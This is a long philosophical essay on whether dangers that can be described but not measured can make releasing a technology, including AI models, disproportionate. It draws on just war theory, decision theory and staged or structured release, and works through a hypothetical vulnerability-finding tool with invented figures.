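# Whether unpredictable consequences can make releasing a technology disproportionate

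## What it means to withhold a technology as disproportionate

Proportionality, in ethics and in law, is the requirement that the harm an act causes not be excessive in relation to the good it does. Lawyers and philosophers have developed the idea most fully for war, but people also apply it to inventions. Withholding a technology means refusing general access to it, by never building it or by restricting or delaying its use. One reason to do so is that releasing it would do harm out of proportion to its benefits. This judgement is familiar when people can estimate both the harm and the benefit, and regulators of medicines make it routinely. It is much less familiar when people can describe a technology's dangers but cannot measure them.

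*The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* (2020) reports that civilian and military innovators now combine technologies such as artificial intelligence, human enhancement and cyber tools in ways that they themselves find hard to control, and that the resulting uncertainty has made enthusiasm for developing them uneven at best. In 2015, Roff drew a stronger conclusion about lethal autonomous weapons. According to *The Automation of Authority*, she argued that a state fails the proportionality requirement if it knowingly plans to fight with them, even in the clearest case of a defensive war, because of the likely effects on how the war ends and on whether the state achieves its just causes. Her argument relies on effects she considers likely, whereas the general argument about technology has no such estimate to rely on.

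### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Releasing the technology will have serious effects of a kind that people can foresee.
2. Nobody can measure those effects, in the sense of putting their probability or their size within useful bounds.
3. Harm that may be so large is out of proportion to the good one can expect from release.
4. So release is wrong, and whoever controls the technology ought to withhold it.

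Most of the difficulty lies in getting from step 2 to step 3. Step 2 identifies a gap in knowledge, while step 3 is a comparison, which normally needs two quantities. Someone who cannot weigh a parcel cannot tell whether it is too heavy for a shelf, though she may still have good reason not to put it there. A defender of the argument therefore has to add something. One candidate is a precautionary principle, a rule that lets or requires people to act against a serious possible harm before science has established it. *The Idea of Precaution* examines a strong version, on which the duty to prevent or limit damage holds even if all anyone knows about its probability is that it is above zero. Another candidate is an account of proportionality on which the mere possibility of a very large harm counts for something in the comparison.

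Step 4 also goes further than the premises support. Even if releasing a technology to everyone would be disproportionate, it does not follow that nobody should have it, because there are many ways to release it to some people or under some conditions.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"Nobody can measure those effects" could describe several situations. *Back to WHAT?* (Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues, 2020), a paper on the ethics of deliberately infecting volunteers with Covid-19 for research, distinguishes between risk, strict uncertainty and ignorance.

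In a decision under risk, the person choosing knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each. A gambler at a roulette table is in roughly this position, but Hansson (2009) remarks in *From the casino to the jungle* that real-life decisions are seldom as clear.

A person deciding under uncertainty knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. *The ethics of uncertainty* (Tannert, Elvers and Jandrig, 2007) mentions leaving the house without an umbrella. The person will get wet or stay dry, but if she has seen no forecast, she doesn't know how likely either is. Even if a forecast put the probability of rain "between 0.1 and 0.4", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, decision theorists would still class this as uncertainty because the probability is only partly determined.

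Under ignorance, people cannot list every possible outcome. Anyone who puts savings into shares for forty years is partly in this state. Zeckhauser observes that investors often do not know which future states are possible, so they cannot sensibly assign probabilities to them.

Writers do not agree on these labels. Hansson illustrates uncertainty with an expedition into a jungle that may contain unknown dangers, which is closer to ignorance by the definitions above. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, adds a state of ambiguity, in which people dispute how to characterise or value outcomes, sometimes even those that have already occurred. He also points out that all these states tend to occur together in practice.

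The argument about withholding depends on the distinction between effects that cannot be measured and effects that nobody foresaw. Stirling's examples of unforeseen effects include the thinning of the ozone layer and BSE, the cattle disease. Regulators had not anticipated the mechanisms behind these harms, so they had no basis for calculating the risk. Such harms cannot support step 1, which requires an effect that people can name in advance. The general possibility of surprise doesn't single out any one technology for withholding either, since every technology may have unforeseen effects, and some unforeseen effects are beneficial.

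An unmeasurable effect, by contrast, is one that people have identified but cannot quantify. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* describes the European Food Safety Authority's category for this, "unquantified uncertainties", which assessors recognise as relevant but cannot include in their numerical result. It gives two reasons why this happens. Sometimes the question is too poorly defined to have a numerical answer, which is probably true of whether a product will "destabilise society" until somebody defines what would count. In other cases the question is clear, but assessors don't yet have the evidence to make any quantitative judgement. The first problem requires redrafting the question, and the second requires more evidence. Because the second problem depends on who is assessing and when, step 2 should read "nobody can measure these effects yet",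 which leaves open whether a year of testing would help.

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into classes of risk. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, objects that this assumes probabilities nobody can calculate. She argues that for some systems both the harms and their likelihood are unknown, so regulators face "unknown unknowns" and should not speak of risks at all. Her complaint about missing probabilities is fair, but "unknown unknowns" overstates the case for many of the dangers that people cite as grounds for withholding an AI system. For instance, anyone can describe the danger of a system helping with attacks on computer networks, but we lack a figure for how much of this a given release would cause.

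An objection to the whole scheme comes from the forum post *Risk and uncertainty*, which denies that knowing the probabilities and not knowing them are two fundamentally different situations. People's basis for an estimate can be anywhere from extremely good to almost nonexistent. This seems right, but the argument from unmeasurable effects doesn't need a sharp boundary between the two. Step 2 is only about *useful* bounds, and how narrow an estimate must be to be useful depends on the decision.

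### The flaw-finder example

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a developer has built a software tool, the flaw-finder, that locates security flaws in other people's programs. Maintainers can use it to repair the flaws, and criminals can use it to exploit them. Releasing it would bring 1,000 units of benefit, and ordinary misuse would cause 200 units of harm. Release could also lead to a chain of failures, in which one exploited flaw disables systems that many others depend on, causing a further 20,000 units of harm.

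Here *p* is the probability that the tool is of the kind that sets off this chain, not a rate of accidents per use. Release leads to a net loss of 19,200 units if the tool is of that kind and a net gain of 800 if it is not. The developer does not know which kind it is, and the best available estimates of *p* run from 0.01% to 5%, a five-hundredfold range.

Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the expected net value of release:

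$$(1-p)\times 800 + p\times(800-20{,}000) = 800 - 20{,}000p$$

At the bottom of the range this comes to 798 units, so release looks almost free of danger, but at the top it comes to −200. Release breaks even when 20,000*p* equals 800, or *p* = 4%, which lies inside the range of estimates.

At least for someone who decides by expected value, the effect is unmeasurable in the relevant sense if the range of estimates includes the point at which the decision changes, however wide or narrow that range is. Had the estimates run from 0.01% to 3%, they would have differed by a factor of 300, but every one of them would have given releasing the technology a positive expected value. Estimates between 3.9% and 4.1% would be very precise but would not settle whether to release it. Whether one should decide by expected value is a further dispute.

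If the developer's engineers test the tool and find no sign of the chain, that is a reason to lower *p*, but with 20,000 units at stake it is a poor reason to treat the tool as safe and drop *p* from the calculation. Hansson (2004) gives a similar example in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. A man searching for mislaid ammunition opens a revolver, checks it carefully and concludes that it is empty. He may say he knows it is unloaded, but if somebody then points it at his head and asks whether he minds the trigger being pulled, he can reasonably say that he does. Hansson argues that people have to treat many uncertain things as settled in order to get anything done, and that it is rational to reconsider them when the stakes rise.

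### Forms of withholding

Developers can release AI systems to different degrees, although discussion often treats release as a choice between open and closed, which Seger and colleagues call a false dichotomy in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) provides the standard classification, with six levels of access from fully closed to fully open. It covers only finished systems, so it leaves out the most complete form of withholding, which is not building the technology. It also doesn't list an embargo as a separate level. Under an embargo, a developer keeps a finished technology from everyone outside until a certain date or until a condition is met, such as the completion of a test.

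A milder form of withholding is to give access only to selected users, as when the maker of the flaw-finder supplies it only to the maintainers of important software. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses a version of this in which defenders receive an AI model before the public does. The head start is worth having only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. Selected users may also pass the technology on, and Solaiman notes that a developer cannot fully monitor this when users can download the system.

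In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and studies the effects between them. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes of increasing power over nine months. Stability AI planned something similar for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, beginning with access through its own servers, but twelve days later somebody leaked the model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone with enough computing power can use to run it.

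Hosted access without open weights is the mildest form of withholding. Anyone, or anyone who pays, may use the system, but it runs on the developer's machines, so the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and cut people off. Shevlane named this arrangement structured access. Publishing the weights ends this control. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats a list by Kapoor and colleagues of what distinguishes open-weight models: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run them locally, and the developer's inability to withdraw access or monitor use.

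All the schemes so far leave these decisions with the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes giving them to regulating bodies, which would administer tiers of access based on users' purposes and safety.

### Two charges of disproportion

Withholding comes in degrees and has drawbacks, so it can be disproportionate, as release can. A release is disproportionate if its harm is excessive in relation to its good, and a restriction is disproportionate if its drawbacks are excessive in relation to the danger it removes. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) describes the considerations relevant to restrictions: whether the reduction in risk is worth the cost of the measure, and whether the measure spoils the overall benefit of the system.

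Whether a release is disproportionate and whether a restriction is disproportionate are separate questions, and the answer to one does not always settle the other. The flaw-finder shows why. Suppose *p* is 5% and the developer could also offer the tool as a hosted service. Fewer people would benefit and fewer would misuse it, and because the developer could switch the service off at the first sign of trouble, a chain of failures would cause 2,000 units of harm instead of 20,000. These additional figures are also invented.

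| Option | Benefit | Ordinary misuse | Expected loss from the chain | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | −200 |
| Hosted service | 700 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving from the hosted service to open release adds 300 units of benefit and 1,000 of expected harm, so the charge that open release is disproportionate looks sound. Moving from the hosted service to no release removes 200 units of expected harm but gives up 700 of benefit, so the same charge against complete withholding also looks sound. Both charges can also fail. If the only options were open release and no release, and *p* were 4.2%, release would add 1,000 units of benefit and 1,040 of expected harm. Few people would call either option excessive.

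The two charges also depend on different facts. A restriction can do harm beyond forgoing benefits. Solaiman's main worry about closed systems is that they concentrate power in the few organisations able to build them. A restriction may also fail to hold back the people it is aimed at. Commey models how long different groups take to find a substitute for a restricted AI model, by theft, by copying its behaviour, or from a competitor. In his baseline, well-resourced attackers need about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43, so the restriction leaves defenders without the capability for longer than these attackers. He chose those figures for the model and did not measure them. He also stresses that such a result does not show that release is better, because release most helps opportunistic attackers who have no other route to the capability, and nobody can recall copies of published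 weights. Still, judging whether a restriction is disproportionate requires knowing whom it delays and for how long, and even a good estimate of *p* does not supply that.

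## What a proportionality judgement compares

Anyone who calls a release disproportionate needs a way to weigh its harm against its good. Just war theory, which sets out when it is right to go to war and how it is right to fight, offers one. It requires that both the decision to go to war and each act within the war be proportionate.

### Going to war and fighting it

A government may have a just cause for war, meaning a wrong serious enough to justify fighting, and still be wrong to fight because of the destruction the war would cause. Thomas Hurka's example in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* is the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. NATO had a just cause for defending the country, but most people think doing so would have been terribly wrong because it risked a global nuclear war. Hurka doesn't estimate the size of that risk, and the judgement is convincing without an estimate.

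Once a war has begun, commanders face the same question about single attacks. Hurka writes that bombing a vital munitions factory can be proportionate even if it unavoidably kills a few civilians, but killing thousands of civilians for a trivial military goal cannot be. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, similarly prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

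Jeff McMahan (2016), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, argues that military advantage is the wrong thing to weigh against civilian lives. An advantage is good only if the army uses it for something good, and an advantage for the Nazis was bad. He would weigh harm to civilians mainly against what the attack contributes to a justified aim. On this view, soldiers fighting an unjust war can hardly ever harm civilians proportionately. McMahan accepts this conclusion about morality, but he would probably leave the law as it is for now, partly because it gives soldiers no reliable way to find out whether their own war is just.

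### Liability and the lesser evil

How much harm an act may do depends partly on whom it harms. Someone who threatens others without justification can lose his right not to be harmed in their defence. McMahan's *Proportionate Defense* calls such a person liable to that harm. A person can be liable to harm she doesn't deserve. For example, a driver distracted by her phone doesn't deserve to die, but she is liable to be killed if that is the only way to stop her from running over a pedestrian. The victim of a vicious pinch, however, has to put up with it if she can escape only by killing the pincher, because he isn't liable to that much harm. Harming someone more than he is liable to be harmed is disproportionate in what McMahan calls the narrow sense.

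Wide proportionality concerns harm to people who are not liable to it. In 1984 Bernard Goetz shot four panhandlers in a New York subway car. McMahan considers the shooting disproportionate in the narrow sense. He considers it disproportionate in the wide sense too, because Goetz exposed the other passengers, who could not leave the car, to risks that were clearly excessive in relation to whatever threat he faced.

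The justification for harming bystanders, when there is one, is usually that it is the lesser evil. McMahan warns against taking the phrase literally, because the harm prevented has to be substantially greater than the harm caused. Suppose soldiers can save 20 civilians by destroying a military target, but the strike will unavoidably kill 10 others. He judges the strike disproportionate, because the constraint against killing people is stronger than the reason to save them.

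McMahan uses the trolley problem to suggest how much greater the good must be. In this thought experiment, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one, and most people think she may do so. He speculates that philosophers have kept to five because far fewer people would accept diverting the trolley to save only four or three. He adds that many people would require six or more if saving the group meant creating a new threat, such as setting off a bomb, rather than redirecting an existing one. These are guesses about common intuitions, and they apply only to killing.

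In a variant of the strike case, McMahan imagines that the attack kills no civilians but kills 10 enemy soldiers who are also medics and would have performed life-saving surgery on 10 civilians. Ten civilians die as a result of either strike, but he thinks the second is proportionate because preventing a rescue is easier to justify than killing. So judging proportionality involves more than adding up deaths on each side.

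### Necessity and the baseline

McMahan judges whether a defensive act is proportionate by comparing it with doing nothing about the threat, and whether it is necessary by comparing it with other means of averting the same threat. An act is unnecessary if another means would do less harm and be at least as likely to work. It may also be unnecessary if another means would be slightly less likely to work but would spare bystanders a great deal of harm. A defender whose plan is proportionate but unnecessary can switch to the better means. If her plan is necessary but disproportionate, her only permissible choice is to submit.

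Other writers distinguish necessity from proportionality less sharply. Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, treats necessity as a comparative version of proportionality. One subtracts harms from benefits for the war and for each alternative, then asks whether the war's additional benefits justify its additional harms. *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort* proposes dropping last resort, the necessity condition on going to war. It argues that the most plausible version only repeats part of the proportionality principle, and that other versions can require policies that harm more innocent people. Much of this dispute is about labels, as long as somebody makes both comparisons.

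Doing nothing is a clear enough baseline for a person under attack, but a government that stays out of a war will do something else instead. Gregory Kavka proposed comparing the war with whatever the government would most probably do otherwise. McMahan and Robert McKim objected with the case of a state that would commit genocide if it did not carry out a humanitarian intervention. Kavka's test would count the intervention as proportionate, however destructive it was, as long as the genocide would do more harm.

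Hurka's baseline is the least beneficial alternative that is morally permitted. Limiting the comparison to permitted alternatives rules out the genocide. He chose the least beneficial of them because of another case, about two nations considering identical wars. One would otherwise spend the money on welfare for its poor, and the other on tax breaks for its rich. On Kavka's test, the first nation's war would be harder to justify just because that nation does more good in peacetime, which seems wrong. David Mellow also defends a baseline with moral qualifications of this kind.

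McMahan also has a counterexample to Hurka. Suppose the worst permitted alternative to a war is for the state to collect debts from poor countries, and that it would leave the debts uncollected if it fought. On Hurka's baseline, the debtors' relief counts as a benefit of the war and can help to justify killing bystanders. McMahan finds this arbitrary. He would count only the good and bad effects that the act itself causes, and ignore everything the agent would or could have done otherwise. He would therefore exclude opportunity costs, the good that the agent gives up by acting, from a proportionality judgement.

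McMahan acknowledges that this leaves a gap. A state might be able to afford either a war that would save 10,000 people from being killed or a disease-control campaign that would save 100,000, but not both. The war might be both proportionate and necessary, yet arguably the state ought to fight the disease. He suggests a separate principle for such cases, and admits that it is controversial.

A proportionality judgement still needs a baseline even if it leaves out the agent's alternatives. In *Proportionality and Just Cause*, McMahan (2014) holds that an act harms someone, in the relevant sense, only if it leaves her worse off than if the agent had not done it. Killing a soldier may therefore not count as harming him if a different army would have killed him at almost the same moment. The comparison still includes what other people would have done, even though it excludes what else the agent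 could have done.

McMahan's version seems the most usable for technology. A dangerous release does not become proportionate because the company's engineers would otherwise build something worse, and a useful product does not become disproportionate because its engineers could have worked on malaria instead. The comparison can include what a competitor would have released anyway, since that is not one of the company's own plans.

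### Which goods count

Some real benefits of a war cannot help to justify it. The Second World War ended the Depression, but Hurka denies that raising national income could make an otherwise disproportionate war proportionate. He says the same about the pleasure a war may give soldiers bored with training and the great art it may inspire. He places almost no such restriction on harms, so damage to the world economy would count against a war.

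On Hurka's account, the benefits that count are mainly those that belong to the just cause. Once a just cause exists, some other benefits also count, such as disarming an aggressor or deterring future ones, although neither would be a sufficient reason to start a war. Economic benefits may count if they come from achieving the just cause. Hurka imagines that Saddam Hussein had conquered both Kuwait and Saudi Arabia in 1990 and used their oil to drive up the world price. Ending the resulting economic damage would have counted in favour of fighting him, because it would have come from reversing the conquest, but a boom in arms production would not have counted, because it would have come only from the fighting itself.

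McMahan shares many of these intuitions but rejects the explanation. He thinks a benefit's source, whether the fighting or the victory, doesn't affect whether it can justify harm to a bystander. He thinks economic gains can offset economic losses, most clearly when they go to the same people. If a strike destroys a warehouse of weapons in a third country, the owners' extra arms sales during the war may make up for the loss. He doubts that money for some people can offset death or injury to others. He also gives more weight to benefits that consist in preventing harm than to pure improvements, such as making affluent people richer.

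Hurka's restriction cannot apply to technology as it stands. An invention need not respond to any wrong, so it may have no just cause. None of its benefits would then count, and it could not justify even the smallest harm. Yet people do count a vaccine's benefits when they judge whether its harms are justified. McMahan's distinctions apply to technology more easily. Preventing attacks on hospitals would count for more than providing better entertainment, and financial gains would count for more against financial losses than against deaths.

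The developer of the flaw-finder might also expect to make a large profit from releasing it. In one of McMahan's examples, a man murders his wealthy uncle for the inheritance. The inheritance doesn't count at all against the uncle's death, because only impartially good effects can, meaning those that are good from everyone's point of view and not just the beneficiary's. The developer's profit seems much the same when the harm it would be weighed against is death or injury to outsiders.

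Profit may sometimes count, however. McMahan also says that if entering the Second World War had made some Americans poorer, very much larger gains to other Americans could have outweighed their losses. It is hard to see why shareholders' gains should count for nothing if other people's gains count. The most defensible view is probably that a developer's profit counts the same as anyone else's money. It might offset other people's financial losses if it were much larger, but it has little or no weight against deaths, and it gets no extra weight when the developer is the one deciding.

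Hurka thinks the pleasure that citizens take in a military victory is irrelevant to whether the war was justified, even if they won it for a just cause. A company's pride in releasing a technology first seems no different. A lead over competitors is more like military advantage, because whether it is good depends on what the company does with it. McMahan notes that proportionality in defence weighs only the harm an act will cause against the harm it will prevent. If the same comparison applies to releasing a technology, money the company has already spent on development does not count.

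The expense of acting more safely counts, up to a point. Hurka argues that an army often has to accept higher costs to spare civilians, but that it need not spend billions to save a few. By the same reasoning, a developer may take into account the cost of a safer release, but this would not excuse refusing every expense.

### The comparison applied to release

When criminals use the flaw-finder to attack a hospital, the patients have not threatened anyone. A software company that knowingly left a flaw unrepaired might bear some responsibility for the resulting harm, but its customers would not. Most people a release harms are therefore not liable, so wide proportionality applies and the good must substantially exceed the harm.

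Someone who decides by expected value would release the flaw-finder at any *p* below 4%. Suppose instead that the benefit must be at least twice the expected harm from ordinary misuse and the chain of failures together:

$$1{,}000 \geq 2\,(200 + 20{,}000p), \quad \text{so} \quad p \leq 1.5\%$$

The two-to-one requirement is only an illustration, and the result is sensitive to it:

| Benefit required per unit of expected harm | Highest acceptable *p* |
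|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 1.5% |
| 3 | about 0.67% |
| 5 | 0% |

If the benefits must be five times the harms, ordinary misuse alone does as much harm as the benefits can justify, and at six times the release would be disproportionate even if the chain of failures were impossible. A ratio of two to one is lenient by McMahan's standards for killing, since he rejects it in the case of the strike that saves 20 civilians and kills 10. But he gives no ratio for stolen money or lost working days, and much of the harm from the flaw-finder might be of that kind.

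The expected benefit must also account for the chance of failure. Hurka holds that a war with little chance of success is disproportionate, because its destruction is excessive compared with the good one can expect from it. Likewise, the 1,000 units of benefit must already allow for the chance that maintainers will ignore the tool.

A stricter standard also changes which estimates of *p* are good enough to act on. Estimates running from 0.01% to 3% are good enough for someone who decides by expected value, but not for someone who applies the two-to-one requirement, because the range includes 1.5%. Estimates between 3.9% and 4.1% are good enough under the two-to-one requirement, because all of them are too high to meet it, but not for deciding by expected value. So whether an effect is unmeasurable in the sense that matters depends partly on a moral view about how far the good must exceed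 the harm.

Necessity becomes relevant when the developer could offer the hosted service instead. If *p* is 1%, open release brings 1,000 units of benefit and 400 of expected harm, which satisfies the two-to-one requirement. The hosted service brings 700 and 120, because its chain of failures would do only a tenth as much harm. Choosing open release over the hosted service adds 300 units of benefit and 280 of harm. Open release has a slightly higher expected value, 600 against 580, but the extra benefit is far less than twice the extra harm. Open release is therefore proportionate compared with doing nothing, but it fails Hurka's comparative test if the same ratio applies there.

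Critics who say that a developer should have chosen a more restricted form of release are therefore appealing to necessity, even if they call the release disproportionate. Their complaint does not support keeping the technology from everyone. That conclusion would require every available form of release to fail the comparison with doing nothing. The hosted service passes under the two-to-one requirement even when *p* is 5%, because its benefit is 700 units and its expected harm is 200.

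### Whether release is enough like an attack

An obvious objection to applying proportionality to the release of a technology is that the standard comes from war. A commander who orders a strike uses force, often knowing that it will kill particular people. A developer who publishes a program attacks nobody and may never harm anyone, and any harm usually comes from how other people choose to use the program. Manufacturers of ladders and kitchen knives also put strangers at some risk, and nobody expects them to meet a standard designed for military attacks.

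One reply is that imposing a risk on other people also needs justifying. The passengers in Goetz's subway car had a complaint against him because he endangered them, whether or not a bullet hit any of them. The case against defending Czechoslovakia in 1968 likewise rested on a risk. The requirement applies to ladders and knives too, but they meet it easily because they are very useful and put bystanders in little danger.

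The reply shows that a developer owes outsiders a justification, but not that the justification must meet the ratio required for killing. McMahan holds that the same moral principles govern killing in war and elsewhere. If he is right, war does not call for a special standard, but most releases are not killings. The distinction between doing harm and allowing it still applies to them. Releasing the flaw-finder creates a new danger, while withholding it leaves people exposed to an existing one, which is some reason to require more than a bare surplus of good over harm. How much more is uncertain, particularly when the harm comes about through other people's choices.

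McMahan lists consent as a separate justification for harming people or putting them at risk. Consent may justify the risk to a maintainer who installs the flaw-finder knowing its dangers, but it cannot justify the harm to someone whose bank records a criminal steals with the tool.

Technology also differs from war in that the people it harms are often among those it benefits. People harmed as a side effect of fighting seldom benefit from it, whereas almost everyone who uses software gains when maintainers repair it and is exposed when criminals attack it. McMahan relaxes his standard when victims and beneficiaries are the same people. The benefit then does not have to be many times the harm, and he suggests that an equal benefit may be enough. He discusses an example of Frances Kamm's in which soldiers bomb a munitions store. The bombing reduces the local civilians' food supply, but the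 explosion also scares off criminals who would have killed them all, so the civilians are better off overall.

Suppose that the 200 units of ordinary misuse fall entirely on people who gain at least as much from the repairs. Those losses then need only 200 units of benefit to offset them, which leaves 800 to set against the chain of failures at two to one:

$$800 \geq 2 \times 20{,}000p, \quad \text{so} \quad p \leq 2\%$$

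The limit rises only from 1.5% to 2%, well short of 4%, because the chain of failures is so large. A patient whose hospital loses its systems for a week may have had safer software for years, but that benefit is tiny compared with her loss. She could still have had good reason to accept the risk beforehand if the chain of failures was unlikely enough.

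## Proportionality when the harm is only a probability

A developer and a patient whose hospital loses its computer systems can reach opposite answers about whether releasing a technology was proportionate without either making a mistake. The developer had to judge the release before anyone knew whether the harm would happen, while the patient judges it after the harm has happened.

### Evidence and facts

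Derek Parfit called a moral judgement evidence-relative if it depends on the evidence available to the agent when she acts, and fact-relative if it depends on what actually happens. Chapa (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, applies the distinction to a commander choosing between two attacks. All his evidence indicates that attack A will kill ten civilians and attack B a hundred, and his aim is important enough to justify ten deaths but not a hundred. He orders A. For reasons he could not have discovered, A kills a hundred people, and B would have killed ten. Attack A was therefore proportionate in the evidence-relative sense but disproportionate in the fact-relative sense, and the reverse is true of B.

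Only the evidence-relative judgement can guide the commander's choice. As Chapa reports, critics such as Henry Shue object that a principle cannot guide a commander if it depends on facts he cannot know, even if it explains well afterwards what went wrong. The treaty rule on attacks also refers to expected harm.

Describing what people suffered and what others may owe them for it still requires the fact-relative judgement. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar holds that someone who accidentally kills a person, and could not have known that she would, has breached a duty to him even if she is fully excused. He also thinks that people who act permissibly can still wrong others, and that this may call for an apology or reparation.

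When *p* is 1%, releasing the flaw-finder satisfies the two-to-one requirement, because its expected harm is 400 units. The actual harm will be either 200 units or 20,200, and the larger figure is about twenty times the benefit. If the larger harm occurs, someone who calls the release disproportionate is right about the facts, but she has not shown that the developer decided wrongly. Similarly, a developer who releases the tool when *p* is 5% and sees no chain of failures has been lucky, which doesn't show that the decision was right.

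### The expected-harm rule

The natural way to make proportionality evidence-relative is to multiply the size of each possible good and harm by its probability, add up each side, and compare the totals:

$$\sum_i p_i g_i \;\geq\; k\sum_i p_i h_i$$

Here *g* and *h* are the good and the harm in each possible outcome, *p* is that outcome's probability, and *k* is the amount of good required for each unit of harm. The calculations for the flaw-finder used this rule, with *k* = 1 for someone who decides by expected value and *k* = 2 for the stricter standard.

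In *Subjective proportionality*, Tomlin (2019) observes that philosophers writing about self-defence and war often assume that defenders have full knowledge of the threat and their options, which no actual defender has. He argues that the natural response, comparing expected harm with expected good, is flawed, and he begins to develop a more sophisticated account.

Two hypothetical military strikes show a weakness of the rule. Strike A has an even chance of saving 20 civilians while killing 5 others, and otherwise it misfires harmlessly. Strike B has an even chance of saving 20 civilians and killing nobody, and otherwise it kills 5 and saves nobody. Each strike has an expected good of 10 lives saved and an expected harm of 2.5 lives lost, so the rule treats them alike. Yet strike B may kill five people without saving anyone, whereas strike A kills only if it also saves four times as many.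 This difference doesn't affect the result because the rule totals the good and the harm separately across all outcomes before comparing them. One may reply that it shouldn't affect the result, since the five people in danger face the same chance of death from either strike.

Anyone who thinks strike B is worse could compare good and harm within each outcome, then weight any harm beyond what the ratio allows by its probability. At a ratio of two to one, the flaw-finder's 1,000 units of benefit justify 500 units of harm. If the chain occurs, the harm exceeds this by 19,700, which at a *p* of 1% gives an expected excess of 197. Somebody must still decide how much expected excess is acceptable. If none is, any possibility of catastrophe, however remote, rules out release, and ordinary driving would also be wrong. If some is, the method needs a limit on expected excess, which is a further moral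 judgment in addition to the ratio.

Another difficulty arises when the good consists of small benefits to many people. Some philosophers think that no number of cured headaches could justify leaving one person to die. Lazar explains why expected sums don't respect this view. Suppose a doctor can treat either one patient who might die or a crowd of people who might get headaches. If the patient would certainly die without treatment, the headaches don't count at all. But if he might survive anyway, they count in the cases where he survives. Once the doctor multiplies the headaches by the probability of those cases and adds them up, enough of them will outweigh the patient's risk of death.

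This matters for technology because a popular product often brings a little convenience to millions of people and a small chance of death to each of a few. Lazar thinks a more complicated principle could solve the problem, though he also mentions giving up the view about headaches. Whether releasing the flaw-finder is proportionate depends largely on whether it prevents a few disasters or saves many people a little time.

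### Whether a riskier killing is worse

The expected-harm rule uses probability only to discount harms that may not happen. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, argues that probability also affects how wrong a killing is when it does happen. In both versions of his example, a demolition worker, Allie, blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In the first, she has checked the building, heard nothing, and believes there is a 1% chance that somebody is there. In the second, she hears a voice that might be a television, believes the chance is 80%, and goes ahead. Lazar thinks the killing is worse in the second version.

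One of his reasons is disrespect. Allie is sure to gain the commercial value of the cleared site. If she accepts an 80% chance of killing someone to get it, she treats avoiding the death as worth at most 1.25 times the profit. At 1%, she could value it at up to 100 times the profit, which may still be too low but is much better. His other reason is security, by which he means being safe from wrongful harm without relying on luck. Someone willing to proceed at 80% would also have proceeded at any lower probability, so Bruce's safety depended more on luck.

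One objection is that the riskier version makes Allie more blameworthy without making the killing worse. Lazar replies that a killing can be worse even if the killer is no more blameworthy. If somebody had secretly drugged Allie and made her reckless, she would probably be blameless, but he thinks the act would be just as disrespectful. The dispute matters little to someone deciding whether to act. Lazar points out that if an act's blameworthiness is also a reason against doing it, the disagreement is mostly about words.

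Lazar also has to say whose death the probability concerns. Suppose Allie knows there is an 80% chance that one of ten people is in the building, and that each of them, including Bruce, is equally likely to be there. Her chance of killing Bruce is then only 8%, but Lazar thinks she wrongs him just as much as if he were the only person who might be there. On this view, the relevant probability is her chance of killing some innocent person. Lazar calls the question tricky and says he has not settled it.

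Whether harms are independent of each other becomes important when someone exposes millions of people to a small risk. Two products could each expose ten million people to a one-in-a-million chance of death, but one causes independent accidents while the other either harms nobody or kills everyone exposed.

| | Scattered accidents | Single catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
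| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that anyone dies | about 99.995% | 0.0001% |

The expected-harm rule treats the products alike. If we extend Lazar's principle to them, each death from the scattered accidents is almost as wrong as a killing the maker was certain would happen, while each death in the catastrophe is much less wrong. People who fear catastrophes most will find this backwards. However, the principle concerns how gravely each victim is wronged, other things being equal, so we can't use it to compare ten deaths with ten million. Lazar also suggests in *Duty and Doubt* that we should be more averse to risk when the worst case is very bad, which would count against the catastrophic product.

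The scattered accidents may also have a justification that Allie lacks. Lazar accepts that drivers may impose small risks on other people if they have a licence, maintain their cars and are fit to drive, because ordinary life would be impossible otherwise and the risks are more or less reciprocal. A software developer can claim that it took proper care, but it would find it harder to claim reciprocity, because the patients whose hospital depends on vulnerable software don't expose the developer to any similar danger.

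### A threshold or a full calculation

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome, such as killing an innocent person to save several others. They also need a way to judge acts that only might be wrong in this way. Lazar (2018) considers two approaches in *In dubious battle*. One uses a threshold like the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt", and the other fits deontological ethics into decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. He concludes that the threshold faces insurmountable obstacles and that decision theory is more promising.

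On a typical threshold view, an act is wrong if its probability of breaking a moral constraint is above a fixed figure. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, explains why this can look arbitrary. It would be strange if an act with a 27% chance of breaking a promise were perfectly acceptable and one with a 28% chance were forbidden.

A probability threshold can also permit each act in a series but rule out the series as a whole. Suppose a developer releases ten tools, each with an independent 1% chance of setting off a chain of failures. Under a 5% threshold, each release is permissible but the series is not, because the chance that at least one tool sets off a chain is about 9.6%. Expected values avoid this conflict because the expected value of the series is the sum of the expected values of the releases.

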